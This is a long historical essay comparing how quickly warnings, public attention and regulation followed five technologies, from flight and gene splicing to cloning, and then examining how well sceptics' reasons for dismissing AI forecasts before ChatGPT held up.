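The ban on indecency lasted about sixteen months. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Communications Decency Act and Section 230 (1996)* describes how the Supreme Court struck it down in June 1997 because it was too broad and infringed on other speech that the Constitution protects. The Court left in place Section 230, a part of the Act that had attracted much less notice.

Section 230 removed a legal incentive for online services to leave their users' posts unscreened. In 1991 a federal court had found that CompuServe, an online service that did not screen its forums, was not responsible for a libel posted there. In May 1995 a New York court found that a competitor, Prodigy, could be sued as a publisher because it screened its message boards. Section 230 barred courts from treating a service as the publisher of what its users post, and it protected services that removed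 offensive material in good faith.

Christopher Cox, who wrote the section with Ron Wyden when both were in the House of Representatives, says that it began as a separate bill opposing Exon's. In *Section 230*, he gives its original name as the Internet Freedom and Family Empowerment Act. Graw Leary disagrees about the purpose, arguing that Congress wrote the section to combat indecent material and exploitation and never meant it as a broad immunity. The original name gives some support to both views. There is less doubt about the result. *Liability for Content Hosts* (2019), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, describes the immunity as part of the reason that social media became "a mostly self-policing industry".

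Exon's worry was reasonable, and senators were still holding hearings on the exploitation of children online in 2025. But it was the risk that parents could see on a screen in 1995. The Act did little about break-ins like those Stoll had described, or about companies that would later collect personal data on an unprecedented scale. Congress passed the clause that shaped the industry for the next thirty years in response to a dispute over pornography. Early attention to a technology can therefore produce a law quickly and still miss most of what later matters.

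The law was also slower than it looks. It followed only six months after Netscape's share sale in August 1995, if wide attention dates from then, but Exon's bill was already six months old at the time of the sale.

### Biologists stop their own experiments

In August 1967 Marshall Nirenberg, an American biochemist who had helped to decipher the genetic code, guessed in *Science* that researchers would program cells with synthetic genetic messages within 25 years. He thought they might program bacteria within five if they pushed hard. He warned that people would be able to do this long before they could judge the consequences. His guess about bacteria was very nearly right. In November 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and colleagues published a method for splicing genes and copying them in bacteria.

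Some enzymes cut DNA at particular points and leave ends that stick to other pieces cut in the same way. A researcher can join a fragment of foreign DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium, and put the ring into the common gut bacterium *E. coli*. The fragment is then copied as the bacteria multiply. By mid-1974 researchers had used this method to copy genes from a toad and a fruit fly.

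Scientists at a conference in the summer of 1973 heard about the work before Cohen and Boyer published it, and asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. The Academy turned to Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford who had been planning such experiments himself. On 26 July 1974, Berg and ten others published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments.

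Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) warned in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* that new genes put into *E. coli* could escape from the laboratory and spread, because *E. coli* lives in the human intestine and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. They asked researchers not to give bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins where the bacteria did not already have them, and not to splice in DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. Researchers could continue other work with animal DNA but were asked to weigh it carefully.

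The signatories admitted that they were relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile experiments would be delayed or lost. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to test the hazards and draw up guidelines. They also called for an international meeting within a year.

Many scientists protested the moratorium, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first in the history of science. Time's *Doomsday* compares it with the physicists of 1939 who asked one another not to publish on fission. Unlike the physicists, who continued their experiments but kept quiet about them, the biologists stopped theirs and publicly explained why.

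The meeting, held in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, brought together about 140 scientists and some lawyers and journalists. They agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that grew stricter as the estimated danger rose. Low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice. Riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside, and nobody was to attempt the most dangerous ones for the time being. On 23 June 1976 the NIH turned this scheme into detailed guidelines that any laboratory it funded had to follow.

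### What made the early warning possible

The warning had more effect because the people who gave it controlled the technology. Boyer and Cohen both signed the letter, and some of its footnotes refer to the signatories' own unpublished experiments, so critics could hardly accuse them of not understanding the subject. The field was also small enough for eleven well-known scientists to reach nearly everyone in it.

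They could also be precise, because they were working with an organism that biologists had used for decades. Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* says one could have called *E. coli* the best-understood species in the world, humans included. Someone who fears a particular gene in a known bacterium can propose a specific precaution, such as using a strain that dies outside the laboratory. Szilard could not be this precise in 1933, because he did not know which element to fear.

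Researchers also gave up little by stopping. The moratorium lasted seven months, and no company yet depended on the technique. Genentech, the first company founded on it, opened in April 1976. Most of the researchers relied on public grants, so the NIH could enforce its guidelines without a new law. The letter would probably have met more resistance if shareholders or a war effort had depended on the technique in 1974.

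Some of the same conditions explain the main criticism of Asilomar, that it was a private discussion. The organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls those who attended "an elite group of scientists, policymakers, and journalists". Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium, although they were making public policy. Berg defended the narrow agenda by arguing that a wider one would have prevented any agreement. He was probably right, because people still disagree about altering human genes, but his argument does not explain why nobody held another meeting on the topics left out.

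The public joined the debate anyway in the summer of 1976, when Harvard University was planning a laboratory for moderately risky gene splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who disliked Harvard and talked about Frankenstein, called a hearing for 23 June, the day the NIH issued its guidelines. Eminent scientists argued on both sides in front of television cameras. The city council then asked for a three-month halt to the riskier work, later extended it, and appointed a board of local citizens to study the matter.

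Many researchers expected a bad outcome from this board. Its members listened to months of testimony and reported in January 1977 that the work could go ahead, with a few safeguards beyond those of the NIH. The council made their advice law the next month. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. This episode weakens the argument that laypeople could not have followed the discussion at Asilomar, though it does not prove that a citizens' board would have improved the conference.

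Of these cases, gene splicing is the clearest exception to the rule that concern about risk begins when the public encounters a technology. Biologists had been worried for three years when Vellucci called his hearing. The NIH had already been drafting the federal guidelines for more than a year, so the hearing cannot have prompted them.

It is harder to say whether the alarm was justified. In 1979 researchers fed and injected mice with *E. coli* carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its rules in stages from the end of 1978, and Congress considered several bills on the subject but passed none. The original fear now looks exaggerated, but the letter had called for experiments like the one on mice, and nobody had done one by 1974.

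### "Biologically impossible"

Cloning an animal means making a genetic copy of it. In the usual method, nuclear transfer, a researcher removes an egg's nucleus, which holds nearly all its DNA, and replaces it with the nucleus of a cell from the animal to be copied. Robert Briggs and Thomas King grew tadpoles this way in 1952 from the nuclei of very young frog embryos. The British biologist John Gurdon later produced fertile adult frogs from the nuclei of tadpoles' intestinal cells.

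In 1966 the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote that nothing suggested any particular difficulty in cloning mammals or human beings. The television journalist Walter Cronkite went to Oxford to ask how long it would take, and Gurdon recalls in *Nuclear reprogramming in eggs* (2009) that he answered "anywhere from 10 to 100 years". Cloning a mammal took about thirty years, but a range that wide was likely to be right.

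By the 1980s the evidence had turned against Lederberg. In 1981 two researchers reported that they had cloned mice from embryo cells, but nobody could repeat the result. James McGrath and Davor Solter of the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia were among those who tried, and they began testing how far nuclear transfer would work in mice.

McGrath and Solter (1984) replaced the nuclei of newly fertilised mouse eggs. When the replacements came from other one-cell embryos, more than 90% of the eggs developed into blastocysts, balls of cells ready to implant in the womb. Nuclei from two-cell embryos could still support development to the blastocyst stage or the one before it, but nuclei from four-cell, eight-cell or older embryos could not. They concluded in *Inability of mouse blastomere nuclei transferred to enucleated zygotes to support development* that a nucleus rapidly loses its ability to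 direct the growth of a whole animal. Since nuclei from four-cell embryos already failed, cloning from an adult cell seemed hopeless. Philippidis, in *"Eureka Moment" Helped Researchers Make History 20 Years Ago*, quotes the paper: "The cloning of mammals by simple nuclear transfer is biologically impossible."

The experiment was careful and the results were correct, but McGrath and Solter had shown only that their method failed in mice, and they wrote as if all similar methods would fail in all mammals. They had used fertilised eggs, whereas the work on frogs had succeeded with unfertilised ones, a change that Gurdon says he never fully understood. Mouse embryos also switch on their own genes unusually early, which leaves a transplanted nucleus little time to adjust.

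The claim was already false when *Science* printed it in December 1984. Steen Willadsen, a Danish veterinarian working in Cambridge, England, had cloned sheep with nuclei from embryos. EBSCO's *Willadsen Clones the First Farm Animal by Nuclear Transfer* dates this to 10 March of that year. But Willadsen did not publish his results until 1986, so McGrath and Solter can hardly be blamed for missing them.

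Ian Wilmut, of the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh, heard in a Dublin bar in 1987 that Willadsen had since obtained calves from older embryos, and changed the direction of his research as a result. His colleague Keith Campbell found that nuclei worked better if he first starved the donor cells so that they stopped dividing. In 1995 the team produced two lambs, Megan and Morag, from embryo cells that had already begun to specialise. They then tried cells from the udder of a six-year-old ewe. They fused 277 eggs with these cells, and one became a live lamb, Dolly, who was born on 5 July 1996.

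### Nine days, then no law

Varsity's *This week in scientific history* (2019) explains that the Roslin team said nothing for more than seven months while it waited for its paper to appear and filed for a patent. The story came out on the weekend of 22 February 1997. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Report Cloning Adult Mammal* reported that many scientists had thought cloning an adult mammal impossible, and that many more had thought it ethically dubious because of what it might mean for humans.

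That worry was much older than Dolly. *Forgotten Clones* (University of Pittsburgh Press, 2022) traces how nuclear transplantation, which began in a handful of laboratories as a tool for cancer research, became a matter of public concern in the decades after the Second World War, when cloning was still out of reach. The concern had faded by the time cloning became practical. By the 1990s most bioethicists had stopped thinking about it, although livestock researchers had been working on it for over fifteen years.

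On 24 February Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission to report on cloning within 90 days. A senator introduced the first bill three days later. On 4 March, in *Memorandum on the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings*, Clinton (1997) directed that "no Federal funds shall be allocated for cloning of human beings".

The order was quick partly because it changed little. Clinton had told the NIH in 1994 not to pay for creating human embryos for research, and Congress had added its own restrictions from 1996. These rules did not cover every agency and did not explicitly cover embryos meant for implantation, so the memorandum filled those gaps. Clinton acknowledged that the government was not funding any such work, according to Associated Press' *Clinton bars federal research on human cloning*. Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Bans U.S. Funds for Human Cloning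 Research* reports that Harold Varmus, the NIH director, told reporters the president was trying to reassure the public and give the commission time to think.

Private laboratories could still do as they liked. In June the commission recommended a federal law against creating a child by cloning, because it considered the method unsafe. Congress did not act. In January 1998 Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist, said on the radio that he would open a clinic to clone people before Congress could stop him, and that four couples had volunteered. Six more bills followed within weeks. On 11 February the Senate voted 54 to 42 against taking up the leading one, according to *Cloning* (Stith-Coleman, 1998). Meanwhile the Food and Drug Administration announced that it already had the power to regulate human cloning as a form of cell therapy, which some critics disputed.

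Nearly everyone in Congress wanted to outlaw cloned babies, but members disagreed about cloned embryos that scientists would use for research and never implant. Opponents of abortion wanted to ban both. Scientists, patients' groups and the biotechnology industry feared that a wide ban would end promising work on diabetes and Parkinson's disease. Some opponents of research cloning also did not want to pass a narrower ban that left it legal. The House passed the wide ban in 2001, by 265 votes to 162, and again in 2003, but the Senate did not pass it either time.

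By 2004 members of Congress had introduced about 44 cloning bills, usually after news of a breakthrough or a dubious claim of one. The Center for Public Integrity's *In Congress, a cloning stalemate* (2004) describes "reactive spurts". There was still no federal law against human cloning in 2015, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* (2015). California had passed a ban in 1997 and Britain in 2001, and about 60 countries had one by 2013, according to WFDD's *Cloning, Stem Cells Long Mired in Legislative Gridlock*. A lack of attention, or even of agreement about the main danger, therefore cannot explain federal inaction.

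### Five cases side by side

| | Powered flight | Atomic bomb | Consumer internet | Gene splicing | Cloning from an adult mammal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First credible forecast | May 1900 | January 1939 | April 1968 (Licklider and Taylor) | August 1967 (Nirenberg) | 1966 (Lederberg) |
| First demonstration | 17 December 1903 | 16 July 1945 | August 1991 (public web) | November 1973 (Cohen and Boyer) | 5 July 1996 (Dolly's birth) |
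| Wide attention | 8 August 1908 | 6 August 1945 | August 1995 (Netscape share sale) | 23 June 1976 (Cambridge hearing) | 23 February 1997 |
| First binding rule | June 1911 | August 1946 | 8 February 1996 (Communications Decency Act) | 23 June 1976 (NIH guidelines) | 4 March 1997 (funding ban) |
| Warning time | 3 years 7 months | 6 years 6 months | 23 years 4 months | 6 years 3 months | about 30 years |
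| Attention lag | 4 years 8 months | 3 weeks | 4 years | 2 years 7 months | 7½ months |
| Policy lag | 2 years 10 months | 1 year | 6 months | none | 9 days |

Several of these dates are matters of judgement. Newspapers covered the Berg letter in July 1974, and if that counts as wide attention, gene splicing had an attention lag of eight months and a policy lag of nearly two years. Counting the internet from its first message in 1969 would lengthen its attention lag to almost 26 years. Five cases are also far too few to support statistical conclusions, especially as all five technologies worked in the end.

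Still, some differences are large enough to hold even if other dates are chosen. Attention came slowly where outsiders had little to look at. Using the early web took a computer, a modem and patience. Spliced bacteria look like any others, so most people didn't notice them until there was a dispute about a laboratory in a city. Cloning drew attention faster because people could see a photograph of Dolly the sheep and understand it without explanation.

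Secrecy also delayed public attention and made it more sudden when it came. The Wrights hid their machine, which delayed attention by more than two years. Dolly's lag was entirely due to Roslin's silence. The bomb's lag was only three weeks because it is counted from the test in New Mexico, when the secrecy was almost over. Secrecy also affected who had time to prepare. Berg and his colleagues published their fears, which gave universities and officials almost two years to work on precautions before the public argument began.

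Who controlled a technology affected whether it was restrained more than whether it got attention. In 1974 only a few laboratories could do the dangerous gene-splicing experiments, and nearly all of them listened to the same people. No comparable group could have paused the web in 1995, because thousands of companies and millions of users were involved.

The speed of the first rule depended mostly on what the government already controlled. The NIH could write conditions into its grants, Clinton could give orders to federal agencies, and the American government owned the only atomic bombs. Rules for private citizens generally took longer. Britain needed nearly three years to restrict aviators after Le Mans. The Communications Decency Act was faster, but it was part of a telecommunications bill that Congress was going to pass anyway, and the Supreme Court soon struck down its main provision.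 Clinton's order on cloning took nine days, but it did not apply to Richard Seed, who planned to open a private clinic.

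## Why AI forecasts were dismissed before ChatGPT, and how good the reasons were

Sceptics about AI had far more history to draw on than McGrath and Solter, who ruled out the cloning of mammals from one set of experiments. Researchers had been promising human-level machines since the 1950s, and every promised date up to 2022 had passed without one. Many sceptics also had specific technical objections, and some of the best-known sceptics had built the kind of system they were criticising.

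### Decades of missed dates

Researchers have been optimistic about AI since the field began. In 1955 four of them proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, where they thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language. In 1957 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important mathematical theorem. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do.

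A computer did beat the world chess champion in 1997, about thirty years late. A year earlier, a program had proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. But nothing close to the machine Simon forecast in 1965 existed in 1985.

James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, explained part of the trouble in a survey that Britain's Science Research Council published in 1973. Early AI programs mostly worked by trying out sequences of actions. If there are b choices at each step, a program that looks d steps ahead must consider

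b × b × … × b = bᵈ

sequences. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead means nearly three quadrillion lines of play. Faster computers barely help, since every further move multiplies the work by 35. Lighthill called this the combinatorial explosion. He argued that programs escaped it only when people supplied them with detailed knowledge of a narrow subject, and that the general-purpose robots researchers had promised were nowhere in sight.

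The council then cut its support for AI at most British universities. The Pentagon's research agency cut its AI spending around 1974, partly because Congress had told it to support only work with a direct military use. Researchers later called such slumps AI winters. Another began around 1987, when companies lost patience with expert systems. These programs of hand-written rules were expensive to maintain and failed in cases their writers had not foreseen.

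Lighthill was right about the programs of 1973. His objection is much weaker against a program that learns from examples which moves to consider, but computers that could train such a program well were decades away.

Later sceptics tended to remember the boasts from this period and forget the more cautious majority. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh examined five famous AI predictions, including the Dartmouth proposal, and found that experts were generally overconfident. But most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the early 1970s did not expect human-level AI within forty years. Citing only the failed boasts is cherry-picking, as is citing only the sceptics who turned out to be wrong.

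The favourite modern example came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. According to Neuron Makers' *X Factor*, an online history of the field, he told a 2016 conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because programs would read scans better than any human within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later, more radiologists were working than before, and they were using the programs as tools. Sceptics concluded that if Hinton could not forecast the field he knew best five years ahead, nobody could.

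Hinton knew more about neural networks than about hospitals. He combined a forecast about what programs would do with one about employment, which also depends on radiologists' other work, who is liable for mistakes, and how many scans doctors order. The growing number of radiologists shows that his advice to stop training them was wrong, but it is weak evidence about how well a program reads a scan. Hinton had also said that his forecast might take ten years to come true, which his critics usually left out.

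Few sceptics took a comparable risk, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks did. Reacting to what he saw as immense hype, he published predictions on 1 January 2018 about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050 (Brooks, 2022, *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*). He has graded them in public since, so readers can check his accuracy and see how much change he does expect.

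### Objections to neural networks

Hinton had spent much of his career on a method that other experts had written off. A neural network consists of many simple units, and it learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest kind, the single-layer perceptron, could not learn some very easy tasks. Take a unit with two inputs, x and y, each of them 0 or 1, that switches on when

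w₁x + w₂y > t,

where w₁ and w₂ are adjustable weights and t is a threshold. Suppose we want it on when exactly one input is 1. Then w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t, and t cannot be negative, or the unit would come on when both inputs are 0. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, so the unit comes on when both inputs are 1, and it should be off.

A second layer of units removes this limitation. Minsky and Papert knew that, but they guessed that research on bigger networks would produce nothing useful, and hardly anybody knew how to train one until a practical method became popular in 1986. The guess turned out to be wrong, although the theorem still holds. Readers who remembered the theorem often forgot that the prediction about bigger networks was a guess.

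In 2012 a neural network won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin. Neuron Makers points out that its design was decades old and the new ingredients were more data and faster chips. Some younger researchers concluded that they should simply keep making networks bigger. Most senior researchers expected this to stop working soon, though they disagreed about what was missing.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought that machines relied too much on examples labelled by people, whereas a child can learn to recognise a car without a thousand labelled photographs. He compared intelligence to a cake in which learning from labels was only the icing. The cake was self-supervised learning, where a system learns by predicting hidden parts of its data, and he said nobody knew how to make it. Bengio thought that networks had something like intuition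 but could not reason in deliberate steps or imagine situations they had never encountered. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that networks did well on material resembling their training data but broke down outside it, and that this was a design flaw that making them larger would not fix.

These were fair descriptions of the systems of the 2010s. LeCun had even correctly named what they needed, since a language model learns by predicting hidden text. A group at Google had published the transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, in 2017. But nobody could tell in advance which weaknesses a much larger network would keep. Marcus was confident that it would keep nearly all of them, but he had no more evidence for that than the enthusiasts had for the opposite.

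### Overpopulation on Mars

People who thought human-level AI was far away could easily put off asking whether it would be dangerous. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. In September 2016 the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-running Stanford University project, published its first report. Its expert panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", and thought it unlikely that anyone would soon build a machine with lasting goals of its own.

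The panel's claim is easy to defend because of the word "imminent". The panel also asked for more government expertise in AI and more research on its effects on society, so it was not telling people to ignore the issue. Ng made the much stronger claim that the problem was not worth anybody's time yet. His analogy with overcrowding on Mars works only if the danger appears slowly and long after the technology does. Stuart Russell later compared AI development instead to a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

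Specific forecasts had been available for half a century. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an "ultraintelligent" machine in the twentieth century. He argued that such a machine could design even better ones, so it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001*, but for decades very few computer scientists worked on how to control such a machine.

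The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both based their forecasts on the falling price of computing. Moravec estimated how much computation a brain performs and extended the price trend to estimate when a machine could match it. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, this led him to forecast insect-level prototypes in the 2010s and the first systems approaching human ability in the 2020s. Kurzweil has consistently predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a human in conversation.

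Both men were widely read, but few scientists supported them. In 2007 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter complained that their books mixed solid ideas with crazy ones, like good food blended with dog excrement, so that readers could not tell them apart. The complaint was reasonable, because Kurzweil in particular took an exponential curve that fit computers and applied it to human lifespans, which it did not fit. In 2001 he expected that within a decade medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. Readers who saw that claim fail had some excuse for ignoring the claim about computers that appeared beside it.

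### The model that was "too dangerous to release"

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a sentence or two with several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published a small version but withheld the full one, saying people might use it "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale" (quoted by CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University). Many newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release, and many researchers joked about it.

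LeCun asked on Twitter whether people should stop making babies, since every new human could also spread fake news. The Next Web, which collected such reactions, wrote that the headline should have been that OpenAI had improved a text generator. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had seen the results under embargo while no researcher he knew had been able to see the large model. Anima Anandkumar, another prominent researcher, accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait.

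*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarizes the academic objections as two claims, that GPT-2 was nothing special and so the press should not be covering it, and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate publicity. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton made the fullest case for both, calling the results "interesting but not surprising". He expected any of dozens of equally good laboratories to produce something similar within a month or two, so he could not see what OpenAI would achieve by keeping its model private. Lipton still thought the risk was real, and had worried about the technology since 2015, when he trained a network to write fake product reviews.

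Others took the decision more seriously. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers considered it a smart precaution, and CSET found that AI policy specialists mostly welcomed it as a start on rules for publishing risky work. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thought the headline was overwrought but found the text "astoundingly humanlike".

OpenAI released a medium-sized version of GPT-2 in May, a large one in August and the full model in November. By then, several outsiders had wholly or partly reproduced the model. One of them, Connor Leahy, had planned to publish his copy in protest but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. Other groups had also released larger models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to provide a complete test case of a staged release. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

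The critics were therefore right about GPT-2 itself. But OpenAI had never claimed to know that the model was dangerous, and had described its decision as an experiment. In his joke, LeCun ignored the words "at scale". A program, unlike a baby, can write a million messages for the price of electricity. The critics' weakest argument was that the model deserved no attention because it was an ordinary step in the direction the whole field was going. If dozens of laboratories were about to have machines that wrote plausible news stories, that mattered more than a freak success at one laboratory. Specialists had grown used to the pace of progress, but it surprised a professor of communication who had published on machine learning in the 1980s. He wrote under Lipton's post that he had had no idea computers could now produce such coherent text.

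### Scaling laws and the wall

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for how language models improve as they grow. They measured a model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next word. When neither data nor computing time was in short supply, they found that

loss ∝ N⁻⁰·⁰⁷⁶,

where N is the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters cut the loss by about 16%, and a hundred times as many by about 30%. Similar rules held for the amount of training text and of computation. GPT-3, more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, came out four months later and stayed close to the predicted trend.

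Gwern wrote that GPT-3 met with "remarkably little interest from researchers" until people could try it. One reason was cost. Training it took roughly $5 million, and many researchers thought it absurd to propose spending a hundred times as much, especially when universities could not afford even $5 million. Gwern had also expected the gains from larger models to shrink by about 100 billion parameters, and changed his mind when they did not.

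The scaling laws predicted a future model's loss, but not what it would be able to do or when. No one could have told beforehand from GPT-3's loss that it would learn new tasks from a few examples in the prompt. A sceptic could accept the scaling laws and still doubt that a model that was better at predicting words would ever reason.

Gwern's harshest charge was that AI researchers' reassurances about risk were worthless, because they would make the same statements whether or not scaling worked. The logic is sound, since a remark that someone would make in either case is not evidence, but it is hard to prove what hundreds of people would have said in other circumstances. Gwern also misjudged his colleagues when he thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would change many organisations' plans, much less start an arms race.

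Marcus published the best-known late objection, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, in the magazine *Nautilus* on 10 March 2022. He began with Hinton's prediction about radiologists. He then argued that the scaling laws were observations, like the trend in computer chips, and might stop holding at any time. He added that they measured how well models predicted words rather than understanding, and that larger models still made things up and failed at reasoning. He recommended combining neural networks with the older kind of AI that manipulates symbols by rules.

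Marcus was right that no law of nature guaranteed the trend. But if scaling had been hitting a wall, performance should have fallen below the trend, and it had not done so over a hundredfold increase in size. Better models followed within the year, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, beat its predecessors on nearly every benchmark. Later systems gained from new training methods as well as from size, so the view that size alone would be enough was not quite right either. To his credit, Marcus soon made his doubt testable. In May 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029, with five specific tests to decide it.

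### How often technology forecasts come true

Sceptics could ignore these details and appeal to the base rate, the share of similar past forecasts that came true. If nearly all bold forecasts about technology fail, a sceptic can doubt a new one without finding its flaw. Several researchers have tried to measure the base rate.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), eight judges rated a hundred innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had described in a 1967 book as very likely by 2000. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked forecasts made at least ten years ahead in sixteen documents on technology, population, the economy and other subjects. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military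 Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored predictions of the weapons and equipment of 2020. For Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), the firm Arb Research graded the non-fiction predictions of three science-fiction writers.

| Forecasts | Number scored | Share judged right | What counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans on technology, 1890–1940 | not comparable | under half | fulfilled, or on the way to it |
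| Kahn and Wiener, 1967, for 2000 | 100 | about 45% | good average rating from eight judges |
| Sixteen documents, 1964–2000 | 435 | 35% (technology only: 37% of 128) | happened close to the forecast date |
| Military writers, 1990s, for 2020 | 81 | 76% | a working system existed somewhere |
| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | 389 | 44% | scorers' judgement, ambiguous cases left out |

The differences depend heavily on the scoring. Mullins counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A prediction made in 1990 for 2000 was right if the event came between 1997 and 2003, and wrong if it came in 1995. A technology that arrived well before its predicted date therefore counts as a failed forecast, though complacent readers most need to know about such cases. Kott and Perconti cite an earlier study that used the same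 rule and found that 14% of technology forecasts made more than ten years ahead succeeded.

Kott and Perconti were more generous. They accepted any system that someone had demonstrated, offered for sale or fielded as an experiment, in any country. They left out forecasts too vague to judge, and gave partial credit. They also removed the forecasters' hedges, so that "X is possible if research goes well" became "X will be available", which made the test harder. The ten judges were all civilian scientists employed by the US Army. Some of the forecasts contradicted each other, for instance that aircraft would carry electromagnetic guns and that they would not, so they could not all be right. Kott and Perconti repeated their figure of "76% or better" in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), but it is hard to interpret without knowing these scoring rules.

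Kurzweil's scores vary even more. A widely repeated claim puts his accuracy at 86%, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and 12 as nearly correct. The programmer Dan Luu graded the list behind that claim and gave Kurzweil 7%. Karnofsky describes separate projects that graded the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009 and for 2019. About as many of the predictions for 2009 were true as false, but false predictions for 2019 outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

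Muehlhauser, who had commissioned Mullins's study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes his disappointment in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could have come true in quite different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and they had little reason to be careful when nobody planned to check. The worst problem is that there is usually no baseline. Someone can score 100% by predicting that the population will grow, so a hit rate means little until we know how hard the predictions were. Heinlein got 19 of 60 predictions right overall, but only one of the 17 that Arb's scorers considered difficult.

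Even with those faults, the studies support the claim that technology forecasters were overconfident, but not the belief that nearly all their forecasts fail. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, estimates that Kahn and Wiener probably expected 90 to 95 of their hundred innovations to appear, and about 45 did. The failures included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

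Some of the results count against scepticism. Wise found that people who predicted no change were wrong about as often as people who predicted change, so scepticism was not a safe default. Mullins found that long-range forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. Forecasts about computing were also much more accurate than those about other fields. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication came true, against fewer than half in the other fields, and Kott and Perconti found a similar gap between information technology (87%) and physical technology (65%). The economist John Kay notes that anyone who extended the trends of 1966 would have overestimated change in almost every field and underestimated it only in electronics.

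Success rates in Mullins's sample also varied by method. Forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48% of the time and those that relied on expert opinion 16%, though all the expert forecasts came from a single document. The scaling laws were a measured trend in computing, so on this evidence, forecasts based on them belonged to the most reliable class available, while eminent researchers' hunches belonged to the least reliable.

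### Dates for human-level AI

A sceptic could fairly object that only forecasts of human-level AI should count, not those of satellites and laser-guided shells. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala collected 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when it was made. They found no support for the popular theory that forecasters choose a date just before their own deaths.

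Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates looked the same as everyone else's. Sceptics quoted this result for years, but it came from a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains the mistake, and both men agree they made it. One column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, and they read it as recording whether the person was an expert. The error put Kurzweil, Moravec, Brooks and Good in both groups. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, people working specifically on AGI put 54% of their dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people outside the field who were not futurists. The AGI researchers' dates should still be discounted somewhat, because people who expect AGI soon are presumably more likely to work on it.

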